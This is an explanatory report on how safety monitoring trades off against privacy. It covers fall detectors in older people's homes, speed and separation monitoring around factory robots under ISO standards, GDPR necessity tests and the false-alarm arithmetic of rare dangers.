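# Safety monitoring and the privacy of the people monitored

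## What safety monitoring collects and how to judge whether it is needed

Safety monitoring uses sensors, software or records to watch for danger to people, so that a machine or another person can step in before harm occurs or soon after. Employers track warehouse workers and lorry drivers. Families and care services monitor older people who live alone, and some psychiatric hospitals put cameras in patients' bedrooms. Carmakers fit cameras that check whether the driver is looking at the road, and companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for signs that a user plans violence. These systems usually collect more data about people than the safety task uses, and the data often exposes the private life of the person being protected.

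A woman of 82 who lives alone might have a camera on her bedroom wall. When software detects a body on the floor, it alerts a call centre, which telephones her and then sends help. The system only needs to detect that someone in the room has fallen and has not got up, but the camera also captures her undressing every night, her visitors, the medicines on her table and the hours she sleeps.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the bundling problem. People often cannot share one piece of information without sharing others, either because the format does not let them separate it or because nobody would trust it on its own. A doorman needs to know only that someone is old enough, but a driving licence shows him everything on the card, and he would not trust a birth date cut out of it. The call centre has the same problem,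 because a "fall" alert without a picture is more private but harder to check.

A privacy-preserving design senses, keeps or reveals less about a person while trying to do the same safety task. Whether it does the task as well has to be tested, and the answer depends on what "safe" means.

### Guarantees and measured effects

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will prevent or detect harm under stated assumptions. For the bedroom camera, the guarantee might be that the call centre will receive an alert within a minute if the person falls in the camera's view while the lights are on and the network is working. A measured safety effect is the change in injuries, crashes or deaths that researchers observe after monitoring begins. For the camera, this might be fewer deaths after falls among people with cameras than among similar people without them.

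A monitoring system can do what it guarantees and still not make anyone safer. A woman monitored for falls may fall in the bathroom, outside the camera's view, or the ambulance may take two hours to arrive. Monitoring can also improve safety without guaranteeing it. A lorry driver who knows that a camera is running may brake earlier, which may reduce crashes even though the camera cannot stop the lorry.

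Guarantees and measured effects also need different evidence. An engineer can support a guarantee with a proof or a laboratory test, but then has to check that the assumptions hold in real bedrooms. Measuring an effect requires a comparison group, because injuries also rise and fall for other reasons. For example, a care service that buys cameras after an unusually bad winter will probably see fewer falls the next year whether or not the cameras help. Safety assurance, which means providing evidence that a system's risk stays acceptable in use, draws on both kinds.

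Collecting less data can therefore weaken a guarantee without changing the measured effect, for instance if slow ambulances were already limiting that effect. It might even improve the effect, if people who refuse a camera will accept a sensor that doesn't capture images.

### Where a design can protect privacy, and from what

A designer can protect the woman's privacy at four points: what the device senses, where a computer processes the data, how long anyone keeps it, and who sees it.

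Limiting what the sensor records protects privacy at the earliest stage and relies least on people keeping promises. A pressure mat beside a woman's bed takes no pictures of her, so thieves and employees have none to leak. However, the mat gives less detail and may not distinguish a fallen woman from a heavy suitcase.

If the designer keeps the camera, the designer must then choose where to analyze the pictures. Software inside the device can examine each picture and send out only an alert, or the device can stream everything to a company's servers. Trask and colleagues expect that as methods of computing on data without revealing it mature, companies will find it harder to claim they need a copy of the data to provide a service. They suggest lawmakers could require personal data to stay on the device, or require suitable protection for any processing elsewhere.

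Storage matters because once someone has a copy of data, usually no technical barrier stops them from misusing it, and only law or social pressure remains. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem. Deleting data early shortens the period in which anyone can misuse it, but also destroys evidence. A company that deletes all its footage immediately cannot later count the falls its camera missed or show a family why there was no alarm.

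Organizations can limit who sees the data by blurring the picture, opening it only after an alarm, and recording which employee looked. Someone must then check that employees follow these limits, but an inspector with full access could also misuse the footage. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

These measures guard against several harms. The most obvious is exposure, when strangers see the person monitored naked or learn things she did not choose to tell them. This can happen even without a camera. Trask and colleagues note that detailed readings from a household electricity meter can show when people are at home and even which television channel they are watching. Loss of dignity and control is a separate harm. She may feel it even if no employee ever opens the footage, and more so if her family or landlord installed the camera and she had no real chance to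 refuse.

Secondary use is the use of monitoring data for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it, as when an insurer obtains a person's record of falls or a manager uses a safety camera to discipline staff. People also change their behaviour when they know someone may be watching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that people who believe everything they do is recorded may become more guarded and conventional. In a bedroom, the change might be smaller but more dangerous, such as unplugging the camera before undressing and forgetting to plug it back in.

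### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Two rates describe how well a monitor distinguishes dangerous events from harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of dangerous events that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. How likely it is that a given alarm is real depends on both rates and on how common the danger is.

Suppose a care service has cameras in many homes, and in one month they record 100,000 sudden downward movements (these figures are invented). Only 100 are falls. The rest are people dropping into armchairs, kneeling to find a slipper or playing on the floor with a grandchild. The monitor detects 95% of the falls and raises a false alarm for 2% of the other movements.

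| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real falls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless movements | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All movements | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 22. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are dangerous, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *Dp* / (*Dp* + *F*(1 − *p*)).

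When *p* is very small, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless *F* is very small too. Raising the detection rate to 100% only increases the share of alarms that are real from 4.5% to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% increases it to about 32%. The designer usually cannot get both improvements by adjusting the same device, because a more sensitive setting detects more falls but also mistakes more people sitting down in armchairs for people falling.

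False alarms harm privacy as well as being a nuisance. If an operator opens the footage after every alarm, then 1,998 times a month a stranger looks into the home of someone who has not fallen. Operators who find no fall after 21 out of 22 alarms may also start to respond slowly, which would reduce the monitor's measured effect even though its detection rate had not changed.

### What European law asks

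The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs most handling of data about identifiable people in the EU. It exempts purely personal or household activity, so the woman may film her own bedroom, but a company that provides the means of processing the pictures must comply.

Article 5 requires data minimisation, meaning that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the stated purposes. Adequacy matters because a sensor too crude to detect falls would intrude on the woman's privacy without protecting her. The same article limits how long an organisation may keep data in identifiable form. It also makes the organisation responsible for showing that it complies, so the woman does not have to prove that the camera is excessive.

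Recital 39 of the GDPR, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, sets a fairly demanding test of necessity. An organisation should process personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". A camera used to detect falls fails this test if a floor sensor would do the job. "Reasonably" is hard to apply when the sensor misses more falls than the camera. Suppose the sensor detects 90 falls in 100 and the camera detects 95. The regulation gives no figure for how many more falls the more private design may miss.

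To be proportionate, monitoring must also bring a gain that justifies the intrusion that remains once the organisation has removed what it does not need. Under Recital 4, data protection is not an absolute right, and lawmakers and courts must balance it against other fundamental rights. Installing cameras in a thousand homes might be proportionate if it saved one life a year, but would not be if it saved only a few minutes of staff time.

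The organisation also needs a legal ground under Article 6. One ground is consent. The other five apply only when using the data is necessary for a particular purpose, such as protecting someone's vital interests or pursuing a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override. Article 9 sets stricter rules for health data, prohibiting its use except under listed conditions, such as explicit consent or protecting the vital interests of someone who is incapable of consenting. A log showing that she fell three times in March would probably count as health data.

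An organisation that wants to reuse data for a new purpose, without consent or a specific law that allows it, has to judge whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. It has to consider the link between the two purposes, the relationship in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. A care company would have some case for using old footage to improve its fall detector, but a very poor one for selling the footage to an insurer.

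Parts of the GDPR may change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on their negotiating position for a package of amendments. They want to keep the current definition of personal data, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The final text had yet to be negotiated.

The GDPR presses organisations to keep less data, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include tools for monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept these duties unchanged but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated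 products. It also moved machinery such as factory robots to separate rules, which are due by 2 August 2028.

### How much monitoring can danger justify?

The law leaves the weighing to judgement, and people who have thought carefully about it begin with very different assumptions. Bostrom starts from the worst case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. If even one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, too many cities would be destroyed for civilisation to survive. States would therefore have to intercept people while they were still preparing.

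To show what that could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious scenes go to a human officer. He calculates that covering the whole world, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of global output. To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts, can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them, and closely monitors the officers. These protections restrict who sees which data, but put almost no limit on what the tags sense.

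When plotters are rare, even a monitor that seldom makes mistakes can flag many more innocent people than plotters. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, a monitor that caught every plotter could wrongly flag at most about one harmless person in 10,000 without exceeding that ratio.

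Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." He claims that the likelier a black ball is, the stronger the reason for having the power to stop its misuse. He leaves open whether one exists, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. He also lists serious dangers of surveillance, such as despots using the same tools to crush opposition, and gives no verdict on the overall balance. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* disputes his premises, arguing among other things that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people, but it also depends on the weapon being both easy to make and enormously destructive. It therefore doesn't support a camera in a bedroom or a warehouse, where the worst outcome is one death or injury and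 less intrusive means may exist.

Ann Cavoukian, who was privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, sets out seven principles in *Privacy by Design* for building privacy into a system from the start. One is that the protective setting should be the default, so that people are protected without having to do anything. She says designers should begin with interactions that identify nobody, and presume in favour of privacy when the need for personal information is unclear. She also rejects the assumption that more safety must mean less privacy. Her "positive-sum" principle is that a good design should provide both privacy and security without losing any function.

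*Privacy by Design* states principles, however, and a principle cannot establish that a particular floor sensor detects as many falls as a camera. Cavoukian describes trade-offs as *often* unnecessary, which allows that some may be necessary.

Trask and colleagues make a more limited claim and explain more of how it would work. They aim for "structured transparency", in which a system lets chosen people learn chosen facts and nothing else. Their example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. To do the same with software, a designer may need to hide the inputs from whoever processes them and stop the recipient from inferring the inputs from the answer. For the second task, they point to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. The recipient also needs to verify that the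 data is genuine and that the computation ran correctly. This usually means looking at the data, which is why privacy and trust conflict, but cryptography can sometimes prove the necessary fact without revealing the rest.

Trask and colleagues argue that these tools ease the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, without claiming that the tools eliminate it. They concede that the copy problem can never be fully solved, and that some of the methods were slow and lacked general-purpose software when they wrote in 2020. They also recognise that a perfectly encrypted system can be used for harm, for example to learn how to manipulate the people whose data it protects. Their framework shows how to enforce a rule about who may know what, but someone still has to choose the rule.

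Sceptics of monitoring first ask whether it makes anyone safer. They think much of what vendors and employers sell as safety does not, in which case there is no reason to debate how much privacy to give up for it. An alarm can save someone only if the sensor covers the right place, someone believes the alarm, help arrives in time and the help makes a difference. The buyer may also want the data for another purpose. An employer who installs a system to prevent injuries can use it to speed up the work, and critics of pace tracking in warehouses say that this makes injuries more likely.

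If the sceptics are right that a given monitor is useless, it fails the test of necessity, and collecting less data or protecting it better would not change that. But sceptics need evidence for their claim about each monitor, just as vendors do for theirs. Serious injuries are rare, so a small trial can easily find no effect even when a monitor has a real benefit.

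## Factory robots that stop when a person comes near

A robot arm that moves heavy parts can injure anyone who walks into its path. Many factories fence such robots off, but some let people share a space with them and rely on speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that person can reach it.

Engineers can calculate what a robot has to detect in order to stop when a person comes near. Its controller needs only a signal that part of a human body is within a certain distance, not data on whose body it is, what the person looks like or what they are doing. Some newer systems nevertheless film workers and track their joints, because more detail about how people move can let the robot work faster and closer to them.

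*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two factory cells (a cell is a robot and its workspace) that use a laser scanner. The scanner sweeps a horizontal plane and monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot moves at full speed while both fields are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. The scanner measures distances and takes no pictures.

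Two international standards govern the size of these fields. ISO 10218-2:2025, *Robotics*, covers robot installations in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the distance formulas had moved from that specification into Annex L, a binding part of the new standard. ISO 13855:2024, *Safety of machinery*, covers where to place sensors and other safeguards around machines in general.

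### The protective distance

The person and the robot must never be closer together than the protective separation distance, Sp. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) breaks it down using the symbols of ISO/TS 15066:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, which is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the robot's reaction time and stopping time, or vh × (Tr + Ts). Sr is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, before the brakes act, or vr × Tr. Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking. If it brakes at a constant rate, Ss is half its speed multiplied by its stopping time.

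C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand or arm can reach past the edge of the sensor's zone before the sensor reacts. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

ISO 13855:2024 uses a similar sum with different symbols. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment manufacturer Pilz, gives it as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. K is the person's speed and T is the total response time, so K × T corresponds to Sh. DDS, the "reaching distance", replaces C, and Z covers the remaining allowances, including measurement errors.

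If the dangerous part can move towards the person, the engineer adds another term, SM. SM is the part's starting speed multiplied by T, minus the distance that braking saves, plus any distance added if the part is still accelerating when the sensor reacts. For a robot that brakes evenly and is not accelerating, SM equals Sr + Ss.

The standard fixes K at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. If the higher value gives a distance of more than 0.5 m, the engineer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the result must still be at least 0.5 m. An engineer who measures T must use the longest of ten measurements.

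DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a test in which 20 people did assembly work at a real turntable beside a virtual robot. Their movements supported 1.6 m/s as a reasonable assumption for walking speed. However, ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, so the guarantee does not apply to a worker who trips and falls towards the robot.

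A designer can shorten the distance by assuming that people move more slowly, but the guarantee then protects only people who move that slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed that people in a small workspace move at no more than 0.8 m/s, half the standard walking speed.

### A fine sensor and a coarse one

Suppose a robot moves towards a worker at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. These values are invented but plausible. For the UR5, a small robot arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* used a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds.

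The intrusion allowance depends on the sensor's resolution, *d*, which is the size of the smallest object it reliably detects. Under the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the allowance was 8(*d* − 14) mm for resolutions up to 40 mm, and 850 mm for coarser sensors. The table compares sensors with resolutions of 30 mm and 70 mm.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Fine sensor (30 mm) | Coarse sensor (70 mm) |
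|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, Sh | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.640 m | 0.640 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, Sr | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.100 m | 0.100 m |
| Robot's travel while braking, Ss | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.150 m | 0.150 m |
| Intrusion allowance, C | 8 × (30 − 14) mm, or 850 mm | 0.128 m | 0.850 m |
| Measurement errors, Zd + Zr | 0.05 + 0.02 | 0.070 m | 0.070 m |
| Protective distance, Sp | Sum | 1.088 m | 1.810 m |

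The coarse sensor needs about 72 cm more distance than the fine one, because a whole outstretched arm could pass it undetected. With that extra distance, it also supports the guarantee that the robot will have stopped before a walking person reaches it.

The 2024 edition reduces the jump. For resolutions between 40 and 55 mm, the allowance is now 12(*d* − 40) + 208 mm, which starts at 208 mm, where the older formula ended. At 55 mm, the allowance is 388 mm instead of 850 mm, so the robot in the example would need a distance of 1.348 m. Between 55 and 120 mm, the allowance is still 850 mm.

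DGUV calculates a similar case for a camera or 3D scanner mounted above a robot. It assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a total response time of 0.3 seconds and a position error of 50 mm. It also adds the size of the smallest detectable object, because the device may not react until a body part is completely inside the zone. The zone surrounds everything the arm can reach, so DGUV leaves the robot's travel out of the calculation. The resulting distance is 973 mm at a resolution of 55 mm, 1,450 mm at 70 mm and 1,580 mm at 200 mm.

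Most of the extra distance is needed once the sensor can no longer detect a person's arm reliably. A device that detects only something as large as a body needs just 13 cm more. If the robot's arm reaches 0.8 m in every direction, the guarded circle covers about 10 m² with the 55 mm device, 16 m² with the 70 mm device and 18 m² with the 200 mm device.

A sensor with fine resolution can detect small objects without revealing much about a person. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, can detect a finger while recording only that something has interrupted a beam. A factory can therefore often keep the safety distance around a robot short without using a camera, though a flat curtain may not suit a workspace that people enter from several sides.

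The larger zone reduces production as well as taking up space. It may cover a route that people use to get somewhere else, so the robot stops for someone who is only passing. These stops can also weaken the protection by giving workers a reason to bypass the sensor. DGUV found large differences in how people behaved around the zone. Some kept extra distance, while others knowingly stepped into it when the interruption hardly affected their output. DGUV advises fitting the zone closely to the danger and avoiding corners that stick out into walkways, partly to make bypassing less likely.

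The sensor must also cover the whole approach. DGUV describes a test in which 41 of 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over crawled under a detection zone 300 mm above the floor, but only one got under it at 200 mm. Under the new edition, 200 mm is the normal limit for a zone that detects only whole bodies, and an industrial site may go up to 300 mm only if its risk assessment supports it. Lowering the zone makes it harder to crawl under and doesn't require the factory to collect more information about the people it protects.

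Much of the protective distance depends on factors other than what the sensor records about a person. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the required distance rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m when conditions worsen. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase, and a reaction time 60 milliseconds longer accounts for 0.156 m. Greater sensing uncertainty adds only 0.10 m, so better brakes would help far more than a more detailed view of the worker.

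Humanoid robots make this problem worse. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) finds that the largest factor in the calculation is the robot's stopping time, which depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. A light curtain can detect a person reliably, but nobody has certified how quickly the humanoid will stop.

An engineer can also let the robot touch people, provided it cannot hit them hard enough to hurt them. This method, called power and force limiting, sets the robot's speed according to how much force or energy a collision would transfer. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives the speed limit from the contact force a body region can bear, the region's springiness, and the moving masses of robot and person. Hartmann and colleagues note that the new standard lists limits for 29 body regions.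 These are general figures rather than measurements of individual workers, so the method can work without tracking anyone. However, it restricts the robot's speed, and Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or ordinary physical separation to remain the better choice for many faster jobs.

### Systems that track the body

The standard calculation assumes that a person is walking straight at the robot, even if they are standing still with their back to it. Camera systems are meant to recover some of the lost production by measuring what the person is actually doing.

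A robot that predicts a person's movements needs much more data than one that only detects that someone is near. *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human-Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT\** (2025) describes a system that records colour and depth images, locates 33 points on the body in each frame and keeps 15 joints, including the shoulders, wrists, hips and knees. It uses three seconds of movement to predict where those joints will be over the next second. The prediction depends less on where the person is standing because the system converts the joint positions into directions between joints and changes from frame to frame. The camera must still film the worker before the system can do this conversion.

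Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested how much a robot could gain from data about a nearby person's movements. They used a stereo camera to track 18 points on a person near a UR10e robot arm. Their controller estimates each point's acceleration and calculates how close the person and robot would come if the robot began an emergency stop. If that distance is too small, the controller slows the robot or moves it slightly off its path.

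The baseline for comparison is a standard controller that assumes the person is approaching at a constant 1.6 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the controller adds a 0.25 m allowance. With these settings, the controller lets the robot approach at about 1.4 m/s when the person is 2 m away and 0.56 m/s at 1 m, and requires it to stop at about 0.49 m.

In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, the standard controller completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task at an average of 15% of the planned speed, while the predictive one completed 789 laps at 81%. The predictive controller was less accurate, reaching 93% of the points on its route, while the standard controller reached them all. A third version, which could leave its path more freely, completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points.

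This is a large gain, but it does not show how much the camera contributed. Parma and colleagues gave every controller the same recording of human movement, so the difference came from how each controller used the data and whether the robot could leave its path. They did not compare body tracking with an anonymous distance sensor. The simulated gain also depended on how often the recorded person came close to the robot. A workspace where people approached the robot less often would leave much less lost time to recover.

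The faster controller also did not keep the full guarantee. In a test with a real robot and live tracking, the predicted gap sometimes fell below the minimum while the robot was still moving towards the person. This happened because the person had moved in a way the controller had not predicted, and the robot could not reverse instantly. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the distance allowance, which would reduce the gain.

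Predicting a person's intentions has a similar weakness. *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) concludes that predictions may come late or remain uncertain when sensing is poor. The robot then has to behave cautiously until the prediction becomes reliable. A designer therefore needs a safe distance that doesn't depend on the prediction.

### A camera that only advises

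Bajrami and colleagues used body tracking without affecting the safety guarantee. They installed a depth camera in each of the two factory cells and tracked 18 points on each person's body over several shifts. Software converted these points into positions on the floor and estimated whether each person was working at the cell or just passing. The laser scanner still stopped the robot, and the cameras were not connected to the robot's controls.

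The software used the recordings to help choose the size of the protective field. A small field causes fewer stops for passers-by than a large one, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The software replayed the recorded movements against several permitted sizes, estimated the time lost to stops and slower running, and recommended the size with the smallest total loss. A safety engineer then reviewed the recommendation.

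In one cell, the recommended protective distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity in the two cells rose by an average of 9% during the test. Bajrami and colleagues call these figures indicative rather than statistically representative. They report no similar cells without the change, so other causes could account for part of the rise. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing the full data.

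If the camera got someone's position wrong, the recommendation might be worse, but the scanner would still stop the robot. The participating companies insisted on this separation before they allowed the installation. It also weakens any claim that safety required the camera, because the scanner already protected people and the main measured benefit of filming was higher output. Under the rule of data minimisation, an employer would have to justify the camera mainly by the higher output and show why a less revealing sensor could not count the people passing.

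There is little evidence on privacy around these robots. Bajrami and colleagues found it hard to persuade companies to take part, partly because of uncertainty about data protection, and recruited no test customers beyond the first two. Companies also disliked changing a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change required a new risk assessment.

They also cite a 2025 survey of German system integrators, the firms that install robots, in which 66% said safety-relevant data would help them assess risks. Only 32% thought such data worth using to reassess a robot cell already in operation. Respondents also had reservations about privacy. Neither the survey nor the factory trial reports what the workers in front of the cameras thought, or whether they could refuse.

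Bajrami and colleagues expect that processing images on the device and keeping no raw footage will make such systems easier to accept. The systems could still keep records of where people stood and what they did. The researchers plan to keep position statistics for later risk assessments, and their wider design includes scoring workers' posture and tracking their gaze. Posture scores might help prevent strain injuries. A manager could also combine them with gaze and activity records to judge how attentively and how fast someone works, which is not necessary for stopping the robot.

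## Detecting falls in older people's homes

A fall detector raises the alarm only after someone has fallen, so it cannot prevent injuries from the fall itself, but it may shorten the time the person spends on the floor. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* lists dehydration and muscle damage among the effects of such a "long lie". Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, cite a study of people over 90. Of those who fell, about four in five needed help getting up at least once, and three in ten spent an hour or longer on the floor. The person was alone in more than 80% of the falls.

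A detector can raise the alarm using only evidence that someone has dropped to the floor or is still lying there, but a rescuer may also want to see how badly the person is hurt.

### How each sensor works

A wearable accelerometer measures how sharply the body speeds up or slows down. Software combines the readings from three directions, *x*, *y* and *z*, into one number, *M* = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²), so the device's orientation matters less. When the wearer stands still, *M* is 1 g, the pull of gravity. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) associates peaks below 1.8 g with normal walking, peaks of 1.8 to 2.5 g with movements such as climbing stairs, and higher peaks with hard impacts or falls. Simple detectors raise an alarm when *M* exceeds a fixed threshold, while newer ones examine the shape of the signal over a few seconds.

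The device takes no pictures and works in the bathroom and outdoors, but its record shows when the wearer walks and rests. *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* (2026) describes similar sensors that track how someone walks in order to predict falls. The same data could reveal failing health.

An ordinary camera records more than other fall sensors do. Software separates the body from the background and follows its shape from frame to frame. To protect privacy, a designer can blur the body, replace it with a cartoon figure or keep only a set of points on it, as in skeleton video. The camera still captures the full picture first, so the protection depends on what happens to the original video. Furniture can hide parts of the body, so *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (2026) includes a test on videos in which most frames show only part of the person.

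Depth sensors measure the distance to each point in view, so they record the body's shape and height but not its colours. Thermal sensors record warmth, and a common model has a grid of 32 × 24 points, enough to show a warm body and its posture but not a face. Both kinds can still show how many people are in the room and when they lie down. *MISO* (2023) combines depth with an ordinary colour camera and detects long inactivity instead of the fall itself. It could detect someone lying on the floor even if the camera missed the fall, but it must track the person's activity all day.

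Many recent radar systems send out a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, a method called frequency-modulated continuous wave, or FMCW. An echo from a person at distance *d* returns after 2*d*/*c* seconds, where *c* is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has reached a higher frequency than the echo's. If *f* is the difference and *S* is the rate at which the transmitted frequency rises, then *d* = *cf*/(2*S*).

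*A Survey on Radar-Based Fall Detection* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) explains that radar measures speed from changes in the echo's phase, which is its position within a wave cycle. Several antennas together give the direction. A fall appears as a fast downward movement or a body at floor height.

### Tests in which people act the falls

Researchers cannot safely make older people fall, so most test detectors on volunteers who pretend to fall. *Fall Detection in Ambient-Assisted Living Environments Using FMCW Radars and Deep Learning* (Fard, Mashhadigholamali and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 94.33% and an F1 score of 93.5% for a system with two wall-mounted radars. F1 combines the share of falls detected with the share of alarms that are real, and is high only when both are high.

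In this study, eleven healthy people sat on a sofa, lay on a sofa and lay on the floor, at five places in one living room. None of them fell, even on purpose. The software learned from ten of the people, and the reported scores come from the eleventh. A third of the test samples counted as falls, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been 67% accurate. The study shows that radar can usually distinguish a new person lying on the floor from the same person on a sofa, in the room used for training, but it doesn't test whether the system detects a fall.

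The results suggest that height is more useful to the software than horizontal direction. It scored 89.04% with distance and height, but 81.38% with distance and horizontal direction. Height probably helps because it distinguishes a person on a sofa from a person on the floor. Junca and Junca cite a similar result for a detector that listens for falls, where adding the height of the sound's source cut false alarms from 32 an hour to 5.

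The evidence for blurred video is weaker. Ursul and Muzamal, in *A Dynamic Blurring Approach with EfficientNet and LSTM to Enhance Privacy*, report 100% on every measure, but their test contained only six falls, taken from a public collection of 30 acted by five people. A detector that catches 60% of falls would catch all six about one time in 21. Ursul and Muzamal also did not compare detection with and without the blur, so their result cannot show that blurring doesn't make detection worse.

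A fair comparison of sensors would use recordings of the same falls from each one. *Multimodal dataset for sensor fusion in fall detection* (Taramasco, Pineiro and colleagues, 2025) provides such recordings from an accelerometer, a thermal camera, a radar and a laser depth sensor. The researchers left out ordinary cameras to protect privacy. Ten people in their twenties fell onto gymnastics mats in one room. The paper describes how each signal changes during a fall, but this does not establish which sensor detects the most falls.

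None of these studies shows that an ordinary camera detects more falls than a less revealing sensor. A company that wants to put a camera in a bedroom would have to show that it does itself to meet the GDPR's test of necessity.

### Tests on real falls

Fall detectors do much worse on older people's real falls than on simulated ones. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) tested published methods for worn sensors. According to Junca and Junca, 13 methods caught an average of 57% of 29 real falls and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day. In *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) reviewed 22 articles on real-world testing and noted that systems developed on simulated falls perform poorly when retested on real data.

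Aderinola and colleagues measured how well detectors trained on acted falls recognize real ones. They trained six detectors on 465 falls that 14 volunteers had acted while wearing a sensor at the waist, then tested them on 150 verified real falls by 54 people, who wore the sensor on the lower back. The full collection of real falls comes from people with an average age of 76. The researchers also trained the same six methods on real falls and tested them on people whose falls were not in the training data.

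| Detector | Detection rate on acted falls | On real falls, after training on acted ones | On real falls, after training on real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 99% | 37% | 89% |
| MiniRocket | 99% | 36% | 82% |
| WEASEL | 95% | 24% | 80% |
| QUANT | 94% | 48% | 80% |
| MrSQM | 97% | 67% | 68% |
| FallLM | 97% | 67% | 87% |

Mantis, the best detector on acted falls, missed almost two thirds of the real ones. FallLM, which turns movements into short readable codes, helps explain the difference. The 20 codes it linked most strongly to acted falls all involved a hard impact, but the codes for real falls also included medium impacts. People acting a fall onto a mat apparently land harder than some older people who really fall.

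The last column shows that the main problem was the training data rather than the sensor. An accelerometer collects no images, and with suitable training data it caught up to 89% of real falls. But such data are very scarce. Aderinola and colleagues cite an estimate that recording 100 real falls takes about 100,000 days of monitoring. A designer who wants a less intrusive detector therefore first has to monitor many people for a long time, or use data from someone who has.

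No test compares cameras, radars and thermal sensors on verified falls by older people at home. *OmniFall* (2025) adds a test set of videos of genuine accidents, but these come from a range of uncontrolled settings.

### False alarms in one household

Junca and Junca compared Senecta's method with two conventional detectors in an ordinary bedroom with a desk. They had an interest in the result because they work for Senecta, which is developing a home monitor.

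The two conventional detectors were trained on thermal recordings of falls acted out in a laboratory. The better one detected every laboratory fall by two people who were not in its training data, and raised false alarms for 1.1% of the harmless recordings. In the bedroom, a thermal camera and microphone picked out 395 clips during 76 hours of normal life. The same detector flagged 45 of them as falls, a false alarm rate of 11.4%.

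At that pace the room produces about 125 clips a day, so the household would get

125 × 0.114 × 30 ≈ 426 false alarms a month.

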